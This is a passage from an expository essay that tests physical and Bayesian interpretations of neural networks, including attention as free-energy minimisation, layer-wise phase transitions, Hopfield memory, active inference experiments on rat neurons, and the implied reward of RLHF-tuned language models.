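The identity does rule out attention weights of exactly zero among the tokens that the head compares. *Softmax-Free Attention in Spiking Transformers as Zero-Temperature Two-Level Systems* (Sotero, Taghipour and Sanchez-Bornot, 2026) studies transformers for low-energy hardware that compare each score with a threshold, so that a token counts either fully or not at all. No softmax temperature reproduces this. At any temperature above zero every token gets some weight, and as the temperature approaches zero only the top-scoring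 token keeps any, whereas several tokens can pass a threshold. The paper identifies another physical system that matches the threshold rule exactly, in which each pair of tokens is a separate switch at zero temperature. Both descriptions follow from the head's formula, which an engineer chose before training.

### A phase transition at 42% of the depth

Alpay and Kilictas use the identity to propose a change from "liquid" to "solid", a claim that could be false. The change requires the temperature to fall, but the square root that serves as the temperature is the same in every layer, so they suggest that queries and keys may grow longer with depth. Longer vectors have larger dot products, and doubling all the dot products changes the attention weights exactly as halving the temperature would. The "cooling" depends on this growth, and Alpay and Kilictas report no measurements of the lengths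 of queries and keys or of how concentrated the attention weights are.

What they did measure was the residual stream. For a vector h with d entries, they calculate

Ω(h) = 1 − (sum of the sizes of the entries) / (√d × length of h)

Here size means absolute value, and the length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Ω is 0 when all the entries have the same size, and close to 1 when a single entry dominates a long vector. In a model with 30 billion weights, the average Ω rose from about 0.69 to 0.90 near layer 20, about 42% of the way through. In a model with 11 billion weights, it rose from about 0.63 to 0.81. In the models with 1 to 3 billion weights, it stayed below a threshold of 0.75.

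None of these results depends on free energy. Ω contains no attention weights, energies or temperature, so it can be computed without knowing that softmax minimises a free energy. Lowering the temperature wouldn't necessarily raise Ω either, because it reduces the number of tokens that contribute to a head's output, while Ω is high when fewer entries dominate a vector. A head that puts all its weight on one token outputs that token's value vector, and if the entries of that vector are all the same size, the output's Ω is 0.

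A less interesting change, to just one entry of a vector, could produce the same jump. If a vector has 4,096 entries and all but one are drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, Ω is about 0.69 when the remaining entry is 160 and about 0.90 when it is 600. Trained language models often have a few outsized entries of this kind, so it would be worth recalculating Ω without the largest ones.

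Alpay and Kilictas define the critical depth as the depth where the average Ω changes most from one layer to the next. But every curve that isn't straight has a largest step. If Ω went from 0.50 through 0.52, 0.54, 0.57 and 0.59 to 0.61 over five equal steps in depth, the largest change would come after the third value, and the critical depth would be 0.4. Their alternative definition, the depth at which Ω varies most, has the same problem. We would need more evidence than a critical depth of 0.42 to show that something unusual happens there.

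They also prove a theorem about how the residual stream could lose dimensions. It assumes that, over a range of layers, each layer shrinks deviations in all but a few directions by at least some factor. If the factor is 0.9, ten layers reduce the variance in those directions to about 12% of its starting value, not counting any new noise. The theorem, which doesn't involve a temperature either, would explain a loss of dimensions if someone measured such a factor in a real model.

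### What would count as a fair test

A fair test would need a null model, such as the same transformers with random weights. Alpay and Kilictas instead compare their data with the pattern of variances that independent random numbers would produce. But even an untrained transformer mixes its tokens and carries each vector forward from layer to layer, so its activations are not independent. A departure from that pattern therefore shows that the activations have some structure, but not that training produced it.

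The temperature would also have to be determined independently of the result it is supposed to explain. The attention weights depend only on energy divided by temperature, so we cannot tell from the weights alone whether the energies rose or the temperature fell. Researchers could instead double the temperature themselves, by dividing the scores by 2 in every layer, and see whether the jump in Ω moves to a later layer. If the jump stays where it was, the cooling of attention probably isn't the cause.

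A phase transition in physics is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system. In a finite system the change is gradual, and it becomes steeper with size according to a definite formula. Alpay and Kilictas hypothesise a formula of this kind but do not estimate its exponents. Their five models come from different families, so they differ in design and training data as well as in size. A better test would check whether a single pair of exponents fits models of many sizes from one family.

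Kim did carry out a scaling test, on a different proposed transition. Small transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a prime p often memorise their training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, get unseen sums right. Kim proposed that this behaviour, called *grokking*, is a phase transition.

In physics, a system's *specific heat* is the energy needed to warm it by one degree. It is proportional to the variance of the system's energy and often peaks at a phase transition. Kim treated the variance of the attention scores as the equivalent of specific heat and tracked it while training two-layer transformers, with five runs for each prime tested from 19 to 113. The variance always peaked before the network began to generalise. But at a true phase transition of the kind Kim had in mind, the peak should grow as a power of the system's size. The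 fitted power was only about 0.05, and the fit accounted for a fifth of the variation. Kim therefore called the transition a "crossover", meaning a gradual change, and left open whether deeper networks would behave differently.

The stronger claim could have held in these networks, but it did not. The early peak could serve as a warning sign of grokking, but to establish this we would need to know whether it also appears in networks that never generalise, and whether it predicts grokking better than simpler signs, such as the growth of the weights. It is also debatable whether p measures the size of the system, because a larger p gives the network more sums to learn, but each input still contains only two numbers to add.

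### Regularities that algebra does not force

Lee separates properties that follow from the formula for attention from properties that happen to hold in real models. Centring the scores, which means subtracting each row's average from it, makes every row add up to zero. The table of scores also has limited *rank*, which is the number of basic patterns needed to build it. If keys have 64 entries, the rank after centring is at most 65, however long the text. These properties hold for any weights and any input. Lee measured a ratio that follows from them 400 times and got 1.000000 every time, which confirms the arithmetic and the code but isn't evidence about language models.

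Lee's main finding that doesn't follow from the algebra is that the longest key in a text is usually not much longer than average. Lee divides the largest squared length among the keys by the average squared length. This ratio is 1 if all the keys are equally long, and equals the number of tokens if all but one have length zero. Across 5,888 heads in 16 trained models from seven families, the mean ratio was 1.5. Only one head, in a model with documented training problems, reached 26.

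This result could have been different, because nothing in the softmax formula prevents one key from being far longer than the others. But Lee also reports that models with random weights give about 1.5. Transformers rescale each token's vector to a standard length before computing keys, and tables of random weights do not favour any position. So the agreement between trained models comes mostly from their shared design. Training does not change the ratio even though the heads become specialised, and Lee lists the reason as an open problem.

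A second finding has the same ambiguity. Lee tested how evenly the basic patterns in the scores spread over the tokens in a text, using an index that is 3 for a vector of random numbers. In the trained models it ranged from 2.85 to 3.63, close to what chance would produce. The trained models seemed, however, to use far fewer patterns than the limit allows, since 20 patterns captured 98% of the variation in texts of 256 tokens. Repeating the calculation with random weights would show how much of this reduction comes from training.

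### Heat, work and delay

In *The Thermodynamics of Attention*, Sotero and Sanchez-Bornot (2026) extend the physical vocabulary from single heads to training. They divide the changes during training into "heat", the part associated with making attention weights more orderly, and "work", the information gained about the right answer. They derive the minimum amount the loss must fall for a given increase in order. The result resembles Landauer's principle, which sets the least heat a computer must give off when it erases a bit, but this bound isn't measured in joules. It held at all 625 settings they tested on small image classifiers, and at ten temperatures on a larger one.

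The strength of the evidence from these 635 successes depends on how easily the bound could have failed. If the bound follows from the definitions, 635 successes are no better than one. If it rests on assumptions about training, the successes support those assumptions, but only where the loss fell by little more than the minimum the bound allows. Many other theories would also satisfy a bound far below every measured value.

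Sotero and colleagues also used "work" to measure how much each patch of an image contributed to a classification, and it outperformed attention weights and integrated gradients, a standard method. In their later paper, they describe this work as the rise in the loss from masking the patch. That is a useful measurement, but it is close to *occlusion*, an older method that hides parts of an image one at a time and records how the output changes. The comparison shows that masking works well here, whether or not the result is called work.

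Sotero and colleagues' later method draws more on physics. It replaces the on-off units for each patch with random ones, as if heating them, then cools them in stages while recording how the output changes. They compared it with nine rivals on six tests. It had the second-best average rank and never came lower than fourth, whereas the method with the best average sometimes fell to sixth or seventh. Doing all the cooling in one step gave worse results on two of the tests, so the intermediate temperatures mattered. They are careful not to treat the temperatures at which the units freeze as evidence, because they calculated them from the two-state formula itself. They write that these calculations locate the freezing "rather than test the picture".

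Bethencourt de León and Holm (2026), in *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics*, instead change the system so that the attention weights move gradually towards the softmax values, following the slope of the free energy. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 1 at temperature 1, and start with equal weights. The softmax would make the first weight 2.72 times the second. In the model, the logarithm of this ratio approaches its final value exponentially, so after one unit of relaxation time the ratio is only 1.88. If the scores keep changing, the weights lag behind the softmax values and depend on past scores.

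Here "minimises" describes a process, which it doesn't do for an ordinary head. An ordinary head has no lag, because each layer computes its attention weights from scratch. The theorems show how the modified system behaves, including how far the weights can fall behind the softmax, so they would apply to a real transformer only if someone built one with this delay. The equation for the weights is not specific to transformers. Bethencourt de León and Holm note that it is a version of the *replicator equation*, which describes how successful strategies spread through a population in evolutionary game theory.

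A physical analogy can also lead to an experiment on an existing model. Huo and Johnson, in *Capturing AI's Attention*, compare a head to a set of interacting *spins*, the tiny magnets of atomic physics, to explain why language models repeat themselves. Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025), in *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, extracted the query and key weights of every head in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and used them to derive formulas for the most likely next token. When they suppressed the heads that best matched the theory, the output probabilities shifted as predicted.

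This is much better evidence than a proof that the equations match, because the probabilities might have moved in the other direction, or not at all. It supports the claim that these heads help to produce the predicted tokens. It may not support the comparison with spins, because suppressing a head that favours a token should lower that token's probability on almost any theory of attention. To support that comparison, we would need a case in which the spin formulas and a plain reading of the dot products predict different tokens.

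### Attention as a memory

The best-known energy-based account of attention comes from *Hopfield networks*, models of memory that start from a damaged pattern and settle on a similar stored one. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, devised a version for patterns made of continuous numbers. With stored patterns xᵢ and a query ξ, its energy is

E(ξ) = −(1/β) log Σ e^(β xᵢ·ξ) + ½|ξ|² + constant

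Here xᵢ·ξ is a dot product, |ξ| is the query's length, and β is one divided by the temperature T. The first term is the minimum free energy, −T log Z, that attention weights can reach for this query. The free-energy result keeps the query fixed and varies the weights, whereas the Hopfield network changes the query to lower the energy.

To see how the query moves, we can replace the first term of E with its tangent at the current query. Because the first term is concave, the tangent is never below it, so the new total is never below E and equals E at the current query. The new total is lowest at the average of the stored patterns, weighted by a softmax of their dot products with the current query. Moving the query there therefore cannot raise E. An attention head computes the same weighted average if the stored patterns serve as both its keys and its values.

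Suppose the network has stored (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the query is (2, 1). At temperature 1, one step moves the query to (2.86, 0.14), and a second moves it to within 0.002 of (3, 0). At temperature 10, the first step moves it to (1.72, 1.28), and further steps approach (1.5, 1.5), the average of the two patterns. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that such a network can settle near one pattern, near the average of a group of similar patterns, or near the average of all of them. If the patterns are far enough apart, a single step retrieves one of them almost perfectly.

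They also prove that the number of random patterns such a network can store grows exponentially with the number of entries in each pattern. The guarantee is weak for small networks. In one of their examples, with 20 entries per pattern, the formula gives a minimum of only about seven patterns.

Real transformers don't fully meet the conditions for the match with a Hopfield network. *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (2026) states that attention is exactly one step of retrieval when the keys and values are both the stored patterns. In a trained transformer, the values come from a separate weight matrix. The network also adds the head's output to the residual stream instead of using it as the next query, and the next layer has its own weight matrices. So the proof that repeated steps settle on a memory applies to the Hopfield network but not to a transformer's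 stack of layers.

Ramsauer and colleagues used the theory to classify the heads of trained transformers. Most heads in the first layers averaged over nearly all the tokens, while heads in higher layers averaged over smaller groups. This is a finding about those models, but the theory did not predict which kind of settled state would appear in which layer. Its three kinds cover every possibility, because a head can draw on one token, several or all of them. Classifying the heads also doesn't require an energy function, since it can be done by counting the tokens that share most of a head's weight.

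The details also count against steady cooling, at least in those models. The middle layers had both heads that drew on very small groups and heads that drew on large ones, and the last layers had groups of medium size. If attention became steadily colder with depth, the last layers should have had the smallest groups.

Later work has used the Hopfield reading mainly to describe layers and to design new ones. Xia and Jiang (2025), in *Energy Landscape-Aware Vision Transformers*, calculated an instability index from the attention weights of image models and found that some layers consistently settled into stable patterns. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) starts from a more general Hopfield network, which reduces to ordinary attention only if one set of variables adjusts instantly to the other. Removing that assumption gives a new kind of attention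 layer. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) treats standard layers as steps that lower an energy and reports modifications that improve text modelling. Such improvements show that the mathematics is a good source of designs, whether or not one accepts the comparison with memory.

A transformer layer also contains a *feed-forward* step, which multiplies each token's vector by one table of weights, applies a simple rule to the results and multiplies by a second table. *Energy Transformer* (2023) describes a network that has an energy for this step too, but only because its designers made the second table a copy of the first with rows and columns swapped. A step goes straight downhill on an energy only if nudging entry 1 of the vector changes the step in entry 2 exactly as much as nudging entry 2 changes the step in entry 1. Separately trained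 tables generally don't have this symmetry. A researcher can measure both effects in a trained model, and if they differ, the feed-forward step does not go straight downhill on any energy.

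## If almost any behaviour is optimal for some goal or prior, what does calling a network optimal add?

Any list of positive probabilities minimises a free energy if we choose the energies to fit. Similarly, many decision rules are the best possible for someone with suitable beliefs, and in the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out which ones.

Suppose a network reads medical scans and flags those that seem to show a tumour. It can make a *miss*, when it doesn't flag a tumour, or a *false alarm*, when it flags a healthy patient. A *decision rule* specifies what to do with every possible scan. Each rule has a miss rate among patients with tumours and a false-alarm rate among healthy patients. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule lowers one of these rates without raising the other.

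Wald's *complete class theorem* states that every admissible rule is optimal for some prior. Here, this means that for any admissible rule, there is a probability of having a tumour at which no other rule has a lower overall expected cost. The simplest form of the theorem assumes that costs are fixed in advance, that there are finitely many possible states of the world (two here), and that we can choose between rules at random. It also assumes that the expected costs have a lower limit and that some rule achieves each of the best combinations of them, rather than only approaching it. With infinitely many states, some admissible rules are only limits of rules that are optimal for a prior.

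The proof is easiest to follow on a graph where each rule is a point, with its expected loss for healthy patients on the horizontal axis and its expected loss for patients with tumours on the vertical axis. Tossing a coin to choose between two rules gives a point on the line between them, so the region of possible points has no dents. An admissible rule lies on the lower left edge of this region, and we can lay a ruler against the edge at that rule so that no other rule lies below the ruler. The ruler's slope gives the relative weights of the two losses, and scaling these weights to add up to 1 gives the prior.

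The theorem does exclude some behaviour. Suppose each scan gets a score, and the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for healthy patients and on 1 for patients with tumours. A network flags scores above −0.89 on odd days and above 1.89 on even days. On odd days it misses 3% of the tumours and flags 81% of the healthy patients. On even days it misses 81% of the tumours and flags 3% of the healthy patients. On average, it misclassifies 42% of each group. Flagging every score above 0.5 would reduce both error rates to 31%, so no prior makes the alternating rule optimal.

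But this conclusion depends on fixing the costs first. If we can choose them as well, we can assign a high cost to misses on odd days and to false alarms on even days, and the alternating rule may become optimal. We can make any behaviour optimal by assigning a cost of 0 to whatever the network does and 1 to everything else.

The theorem also concerns only the network's decisions, however it reaches them. A table of stored answers can be admissible without representing a prior or a posterior, so calling a network "optimal for some prior" doesn't describe how the network works.

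### One threshold, many priors

The *likelihood ratio* of a scan is how many times more probable that scan is for a patient with a tumour than for a healthy patient. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, a network should flag a scan if

likelihood ratio > (prior for healthy × cost of a false alarm) / (prior for tumour × cost of a miss)

Very different priors and costs can give the same threshold:

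| Prior for tumour | Cost of a miss (false alarm = 1) | Threshold | Posterior after a scan with likelihood ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 1/4 | 0.2 |

Networks with these three combinations would flag the same scans. From the flags, one can work out only the prior odds multiplied by how many times worse a miss is considered than a false alarm, and this product is 4 in every row. A hospital with too many false alarms would want to know whether its network overestimates how common tumours are or gives too much weight to avoiding misses, since the remedies differ. Learning that the network is Bayes-optimal wouldn't help, because it is Bayes-optimal in every row. The last column would help, but only if the network reports probabilities as well as flags.

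### Networks that "perform active inference"

*Active inference* is Friston's theory that organisms both perceive and act to minimise free energy. *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* (Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston, 2022) applies the theory to a class of simplified brain circuits. These circuits have two layers of model neurons, and each neuron's activity lies between 0 and 1. Neurons in the middle layer receive sensory signals and signals from one another, and neurons in the output layer determine the circuit's actions.

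The argument rests on three assumptions. Neural activity and connection strengths change in whatever direction lowers the same cost function. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a threshold term, and its activity settles at the *sigmoid* of the total, 1/(1 + e^(−total)), which is always between 0 and 1. A delayed chemical signal, such as dopamine, strengthens or weakens the connections behind recent actions.

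The sigmoid links a neuron's activity to Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, so the log posterior odds are the sum of the logarithms of those two numbers, and the sigmoid turns that sum into a probability. A neuron could do the farmer's job from earlier, with an input of 1 for a high yield and 0 for a low one. If its weight is 3.045 and its threshold term is −1.946, its activity is 0.75 after a high yield and 0.125 after a low one. These are the farmer's posterior probabilities of good soil, given her prior of 0.5 and her belief that a high yield has probability 0.9 on good soil and 0.3 on poor soil.

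They are also the posteriors of a different farmer, whose prior for good soil is 1/3 and who gives a high yield a probability of 0.75 on good soil and 0.125 on poor soil. We can't tell from the neuron's activity alone which farmer it resembles. But the original farmer expects high yields 60% of the time, while the other expects them only 33% of the time. If the assumption about learning holds, the connection strengths come to reflect how often the input and the activity occur together. They therefore depend on how often high yields really happen, which leaves only one possible prior.

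Isomura and colleagues carry out this matching for the whole network. They integrate the equation for neural activity to find a cost function that the activity reduces by gradient descent. They then write the variational free energy of an agent whose model of the world contains only binary hidden states, observations and decisions. The two expressions match term by term, apart from a remainder that becomes negligible as the network gains experience. Activity in the middle layer corresponds to the posterior for the hidden states, and activity in the output layer to the posterior for decisions. Connection strengths correspond to what the agent has learned about its world, and the delayed chemical signal to a measure of risk. Part of each neuron's threshold corresponds to the logarithm of a prior.

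Isomura and colleagues conclude that any network in this class is "implicitly performing active inference". The identity holds under their assumptions, but little could count against a conclusion about "any" network. It covers networks that do their tasks badly, because they attribute poor performance to false priors. For neurons that don't follow a sigmoid, Isomura and colleagues appeal to the complete class theorem to argue that some other model fits. They also write that they chose the form of the agent's decision model because it matches how chemical signals modify connections. In that model, the agent treats a decision that turned out badly as if it had come from the opposite of its policy. The same network can be described more plainly as strengthening the connections behind decisions that worked and weakening those behind decisions that didn't.

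Wald's complete class theorem doesn't quite support the general claim either. It is about admissible rules, and a network that moves downhill on a cost function may get stuck at a solution that another rule beats in every state of the world. Isomura and colleagues don't need the theorem for their own class of networks, because they derive the match directly.

They make better use of the match in their simulations. A network had to cross a maze from left to right within 20,000 steps, seeing only the surrounding cells and choosing among 256 sequences of four moves. When they changed its thresholds so that the implied prior favoured moving right, the network did better in early sessions but worse later, because it overestimated the value of moving right even when it was approaching a wall. They also estimated the priors from the activity of networks in some mazes, and used them to closely predict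 how quickly the same networks would learn in new mazes. But these networks were simulated with the same equations the estimates were based on, so the success shows that the method can recover a prior when the theory is true. It doesn't show whether living neurons follow the theory.

### An experiment on living neurons

Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, took up that question with rat neurons. They accept that a Bayesian description of the neurons is not enough to validate the principle, which can arguably describe any data. In their view, the description must also predict something new.

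The researchers placed about half a million cells from the cortex of rat embryos on each dish, over a grid of 64 electrodes. Two hidden *sources* switched on and off at random. Once a second, each of 32 electrodes either delivered a pulse or stayed silent. Half of these electrodes copied source 1 with 75% probability and source 2 with 25% probability, and the other half did the reverse, so the neurons received only a mixture. Each session repeated the same sequence of 256 steps, followed by about four minutes of rest. One hundred sessions took around 14 hours. The main results come from 30 experiments on 21 cultures.

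Over the sessions, some neurons came to respond strongly when source 1 was on and weakly when it was off, and others did the same for source 2. A drug that blocks a receptor involved in changing connections reduced this specialisation. So did bicuculline, which makes neurons more excitable, and diazepam, which makes them less so. In simulations where the correct prior for each source being on was 0.5, raising the prior to 0.8 or lowering it to 0.2 disrupted learning in a similar way.

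These results fit the theory, but they would also fit many others. Most theories predict that blocking changes in connections will hinder learning, and neurons that respond to almost everything or almost nothing can't easily become selective. The connection between excitability and the prior is partly a matter of definition. Isomura and colleagues rescaled the responses to lie between 0 and 1 and took the average response as the implied prior, so an average of 0.6 means a prior of 0.6. A drug that raises this average will raise the "prior" whatever the neurons are computing.

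The forecast of later learning is a stronger test because it could have failed if the neurons had stopped learning or drifted in another direction. Isomura and colleagues estimated the thresholds and connection strengths from the first ten sessions of each experiment, then ran the model forward to predict sessions 11 to 100 without using any further responses. By their measure, the error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4%, and they predicted more than 80% of the neuronal responses in session 100.

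But an error of 4% is less impressive than it sounds. The measure expresses each connection strength as a probability, roughly how often an electrode delivered a pulse when the neurons were responding (or when they were quiet). Every electrode was on about half the time, so neurons with no preference would give values near 0.5. The error is the squared difference between the predicted and estimated values, divided by the squared size of the estimated values. If every estimated value were 0.4 or 0.6, predicting 0.5 for every connection would give an error of only 3.8%.

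Such a forecast could not produce the strong correlation that Isomura and colleagues found between predicted and estimated strengths. But a forecast that the connections would stay as they were in the first ten sessions might do quite well on both measures, especially since every session repeated the same stimuli. In the main text, Isomura and colleagues don't compare their predictions with this forecast or with another learning rule. They argue that plain *Hebbian* learning, in which neurons that fire together strengthen their connections, cannot separate the sources without a balancing term. This excludes plain Hebbian learning, but not the many other learning rules that have a balancing term.

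Two details of the method also make the test less independent. Isomura and colleagues could not measure the connection strengths directly, so they calculated them from the responses with a formula that minimises the same cost function. They then observed that the strengths changed in a direction that lowered the free energy. This could have failed if the neurons had become less selective, but it largely restates that they became more selective. They also sorted the electrodes into those that preferred source 1 or source 2 by averaging over all the sessions, so the later data influenced which neurons went into the forecast.

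They also ran four experiments in which each electrode copied only one source, and four in which both sources contributed equally to every electrode. Free energy fell fastest in the easiest version, as almost any theory of learning would predict. A more informative test would be to fit several cost functions to the first ten sessions and compare how well they predict the rest. If they all did equally well, we would know that the cultures learn in a regular way, but we would have no reason to prefer the function that matches free energy.

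### The reward that a language model implies

Developers of language models first train a *base model* to predict text, then tune it to give answers that people prefer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, they train a second network to predict which of two answers a person would choose, and use its score for an answer as a *reward*. They then tune the language model to maximise

average reward − β × D(π‖π₀)

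Here π₀ is the base model, π is the tuned model and D is the KL divergence, so the second term penalises moving away from the base model. The weight β sets how much reward it takes to offset a given divergence.

The model that maximises this gives each answer y the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a Gibbs distribution at temperature β, except that it starts from the base model's probabilities instead of treating all answers equally. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof and points out that it is mathematically the same as the one that justifies variational inference. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, emphasise that the result follows from the objective and not from any particular training algorithm.

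We can also run the formula backwards. Rearranging it gives

r(y) = β × log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + constant

Suppose a question has two possible answers. The base model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. If β is 0.1, the tuned model is exactly optimal for a reward that is 0.1 × log 9, or about 0.22, higher for the first answer than for the second.

This works for any model that gives a positive probability to the same answers as the base model. Even a base model damaged by adding random noise to its weights is optimal for some reward, although nobody trained it with one. The implied reward also depends on the β and base model we assume. If β is 1, the difference in reward is 2.2 instead of 0.22. If β is 0.1 but the base model gave probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the difference is 0.08. A change in the base model can therefore be offset by a change in the reward,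 much as a change in the prior can be offset by a change in the costs in the tumour example. This is less of a problem for language models because their developers have the base model and usually know β.

### Is the reward a kind of evidence?

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the optimal model as a posterior, with the base model as the prior and the factor e^(r/β) in place of the evidence. *Rejection sampling*, a way of drawing samples from a posterior, gives the formula a concrete meaning, even though a reward is not an observation like the farmer's harvest. In the example with two answers, we could draw answers from the base model, keep every copy of the first answer, and keep a random ninth of the copies of the second. Of the answers we kept, 90% would be the first and 10% the second, the same proportions as in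 the tuned model.

Korbak and colleagues use this interpretation to explain the penalty. If one answer has a reward of 1 and another 0.99, a model that only maximises average reward will always give the first. They call this *distribution collapse*. It would happen even with a perfect reward, and in practice it makes text repetitive and less fluent. With the penalty, the target is a whole distribution of answers, and the tuned model can keep much of the base model's variety.

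They go further and call the reinforcement-learning description "just a redescription". They argue that maximising reward without the penalty ruins the text, whereas some methods that move a model towards a target distribution without maximising a reward work about as well as the usual method. This comparison could have come out differently, so it is a good reason to think about tuning in terms of distributions, but it is not evidence that a tuned model does Bayesian inference when it answers a question. The two descriptions have the same optimum, so an optimal model's answers cannot be evidence for one over the other.

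Korbak and colleagues also mention that their Bayesian view doesn't yet explain why average reward rises during tuning roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. The view also gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

Real training may not reach the optimum. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, proves that the optimum is unique but doesn't claim that practical algorithms reach it, since many optimise something slightly different. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from the base model. If training doesn't reach the optimum, a formula for the optimal model at best approximates the model that people use.

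Extra assumptions can turn the formula for the optimum into a prediction. Tan and Hong consider a model that repeatedly revises an answer. They assume that the reward for changing one answer into another is the difference in their quality, and that the base model's probabilities of moving each way between two answers differ only because of how common each answer is. With the formula, these assumptions imply that, for any three answers A, B and C, the probabilities of moving from A to B, B to C and C to A have the same product as those for the reverse loop. A real model could easily violate this. Tan and Hong credit Song and others with observing the underlying pattern in 2025, which supports the combined assumptions in a way the formula alone could not.

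The implied reward also has a practical use. In 2023, Rafailov and others used it in *direct preference optimisation*, a way to train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward network. Developers commonly assume that if the rewards of two answers differ by d, a person will prefer the one with the higher reward with a probability equal to the sigmoid of d. Direct preference optimisation puts the implied reward into this formula and trains the language model to predict people's choices. The unknown constant cancels because the formula uses only the difference between the rewards.

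The same assumption turns the implied reward into a testable prediction of people's preferences. If the first answer's reward is higher by 0.22, about 55% of people should prefer that answer, and if it is higher by 2.2, about 90% should. If 80% of a new group prefer it, both values are wrong. People's choices can therefore be used to determine the scale of the reward, which the model's probabilities don't determine.

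### Does a model that picks one word at a time look ahead?

*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to reject the argument that language models cannot plan because they choose one token at a time. It compares *autoregressive* models, which score each possible next token, with *energy-based* models, which give each whole text a single score and apply a softmax over all possible texts.

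Suppose there are only four possible texts, with these scores: "strong coffee" has 2, "strong leaves" has 0, and "green tea" and "green leaves" have 1 each. Taking exponentials gives 7.39, 1, 2.72 and 2.72, so an energy-based model gives "strong coffee" a probability of 7.39/13.83, or 0.53. For a model that picks one word at a time to match this, the score of "strong" has to be the logarithm of 7.39 + 1, which is 2.13, and the score of "green" the logarithm of 2.72 + 2.72, which is 1.69. A softmax then gives "strong" a probability of 0.607. After "strong", "coffee" has a probability of 0.881, and multiplying the two gives 0.53 again.

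The score of "strong" thus includes the value of everything that could follow it. In general,

score of a token = its own reward + log(sum of e^score over the tokens that could come next)

If the text ends with the token, only that token's reward counts. Blondel and colleagues prove that this rule gives a one-to-one correspondence between the scoring functions of the two kinds of model. So a next-token model can, in principle, take the rest of a text into account.

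The right scores may be hard for a real network to learn. Calculating them exactly means working backwards from every possible ending, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 texts of only ten tokens. The theorem covers all possible scoring functions, whether or not a transformer can represent them.

The correspondence also doesn't show that any particular model looks ahead, because it holds for every next-token model, including one with random weights or a simple table of which words follow which. We can even remove the apparent lookahead from the scores without changing the texts the model produces. Subtracting a constant from all the scores at one position doesn't change the softmax, so we can replace 2.13 and 1.69 with the log probabilities, −0.50 and −0.93, and do the same for the second words. The exponentials then add up to 1 at every position, so the logarithm of their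 sum is 0 and each token's score equals its own reward, with nothing added for later tokens.

How much lookahead the scores contain therefore depends on the reward we started with. If a developer fixes a reward for whole texts before training, an optimal model's scores for early tokens must reflect what those tokens make possible later. If we instead work out the rewards from a finished model, we can choose rewards under which its scores include lookahead or rewards under which they don't.

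To find out whether a later word affects a model's choice of the current one, researchers would have to look inside the model. For example, a model about to write "an umbrella" might have activations that seem to represent "umbrella" before it has chosen between "a" and "an". Replacing them with the activations for "coat" should make "a" more likely. If it doesn't, those activations were not guiding the choice, regardless of the model's mathematical correspondence with energy-based models.

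The term "energy-based" excludes very little. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, apply it to image classifiers, image generators, language models and the optimal tuned models above. They aim to explain how existing methods are connected and to use those connections to design new models, for example by combining energies. Adding an energy for plausible robot movements to an energy for avoiding obstacles should give movements that meet both requirements. The result depends on the accuracy and relative scale of the two energies, so each combination still needs to be tested.

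### Making an implied prior or reward predict something

In the tumour example, we could find out which row of the table describes a network by retraining it with equal costs for both errors. Assuming the retraining changes only the costs, the threshold should rise to 1 if the prior was 0.5, stay at 1/4 if it was 0.8, and rise to 4 if it was 0.2. We could then check the answer by using that prior to predict the network's threshold for a third set of costs. Doubling the cost of a miss would not distinguish the rows, because it would halve the threshold in all of them.

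A similar experiment works for a language model. If the tuned model with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 is optimal for a reward difference of 0.22, then repeating the training with the same reward and a penalty weight of 0.2 should give probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. With the original penalty weight and a base model that gives the first answer a probability of 0.2, training should raise that probability to 0.69. Any other result would mean that the training doesn't reach the optimum or that we inferred the wrong reward.

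Predicting answers to new questions takes more than this, because the formula gives a separate reward for every answer. The rewards for a thousand answers don't predict the next answer, just as Millidge's corrections for past throws don't predict the next throw. Someone has to propose a simpler rule that also covers unseen answers. For instance, a researcher might notice that, with β at 0.1, each apology in an answer adds 0.05 to the implied reward. On new questions, each extra apology should then multiply the ratio of the tuned model's probability for an answer to the base model's by about 1.65. If the ratio doesn't rise with apologies, the proposed rule is wrong, even though the formula will still give rewards that fit the new answers.

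## Is the free energy principle empty, false or useful?

According to Karl Friston's *free energy principle*, we can describe anything that persists apart from its surroundings as minimising variational free energy, and therefore as forming beliefs about those surroundings. This would cover a bacterium, a brain, a tribe and a robot run by a neural network. Some critics call the principle false, and others think it is too empty to be false. Both complaints have some merit, because people use the name for several different statements.

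### From persisting to believing

The argument has changed over the years. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021), in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, give a short version, which comes down to five steps:

1. Write down how the states of a system and its surroundings change. Each state changes at a rate that depends on the current states, which is its *flow*, plus random noise. Equations of this kind describe a *random dynamical system*.
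2. Assume a *steady state*, in which the proportion of time spent in each state no longer changes. These proportions form a probability distribution p, the *steady-state density*. The states themselves keep moving, and energy may keep passing through, as it does in a living animal.
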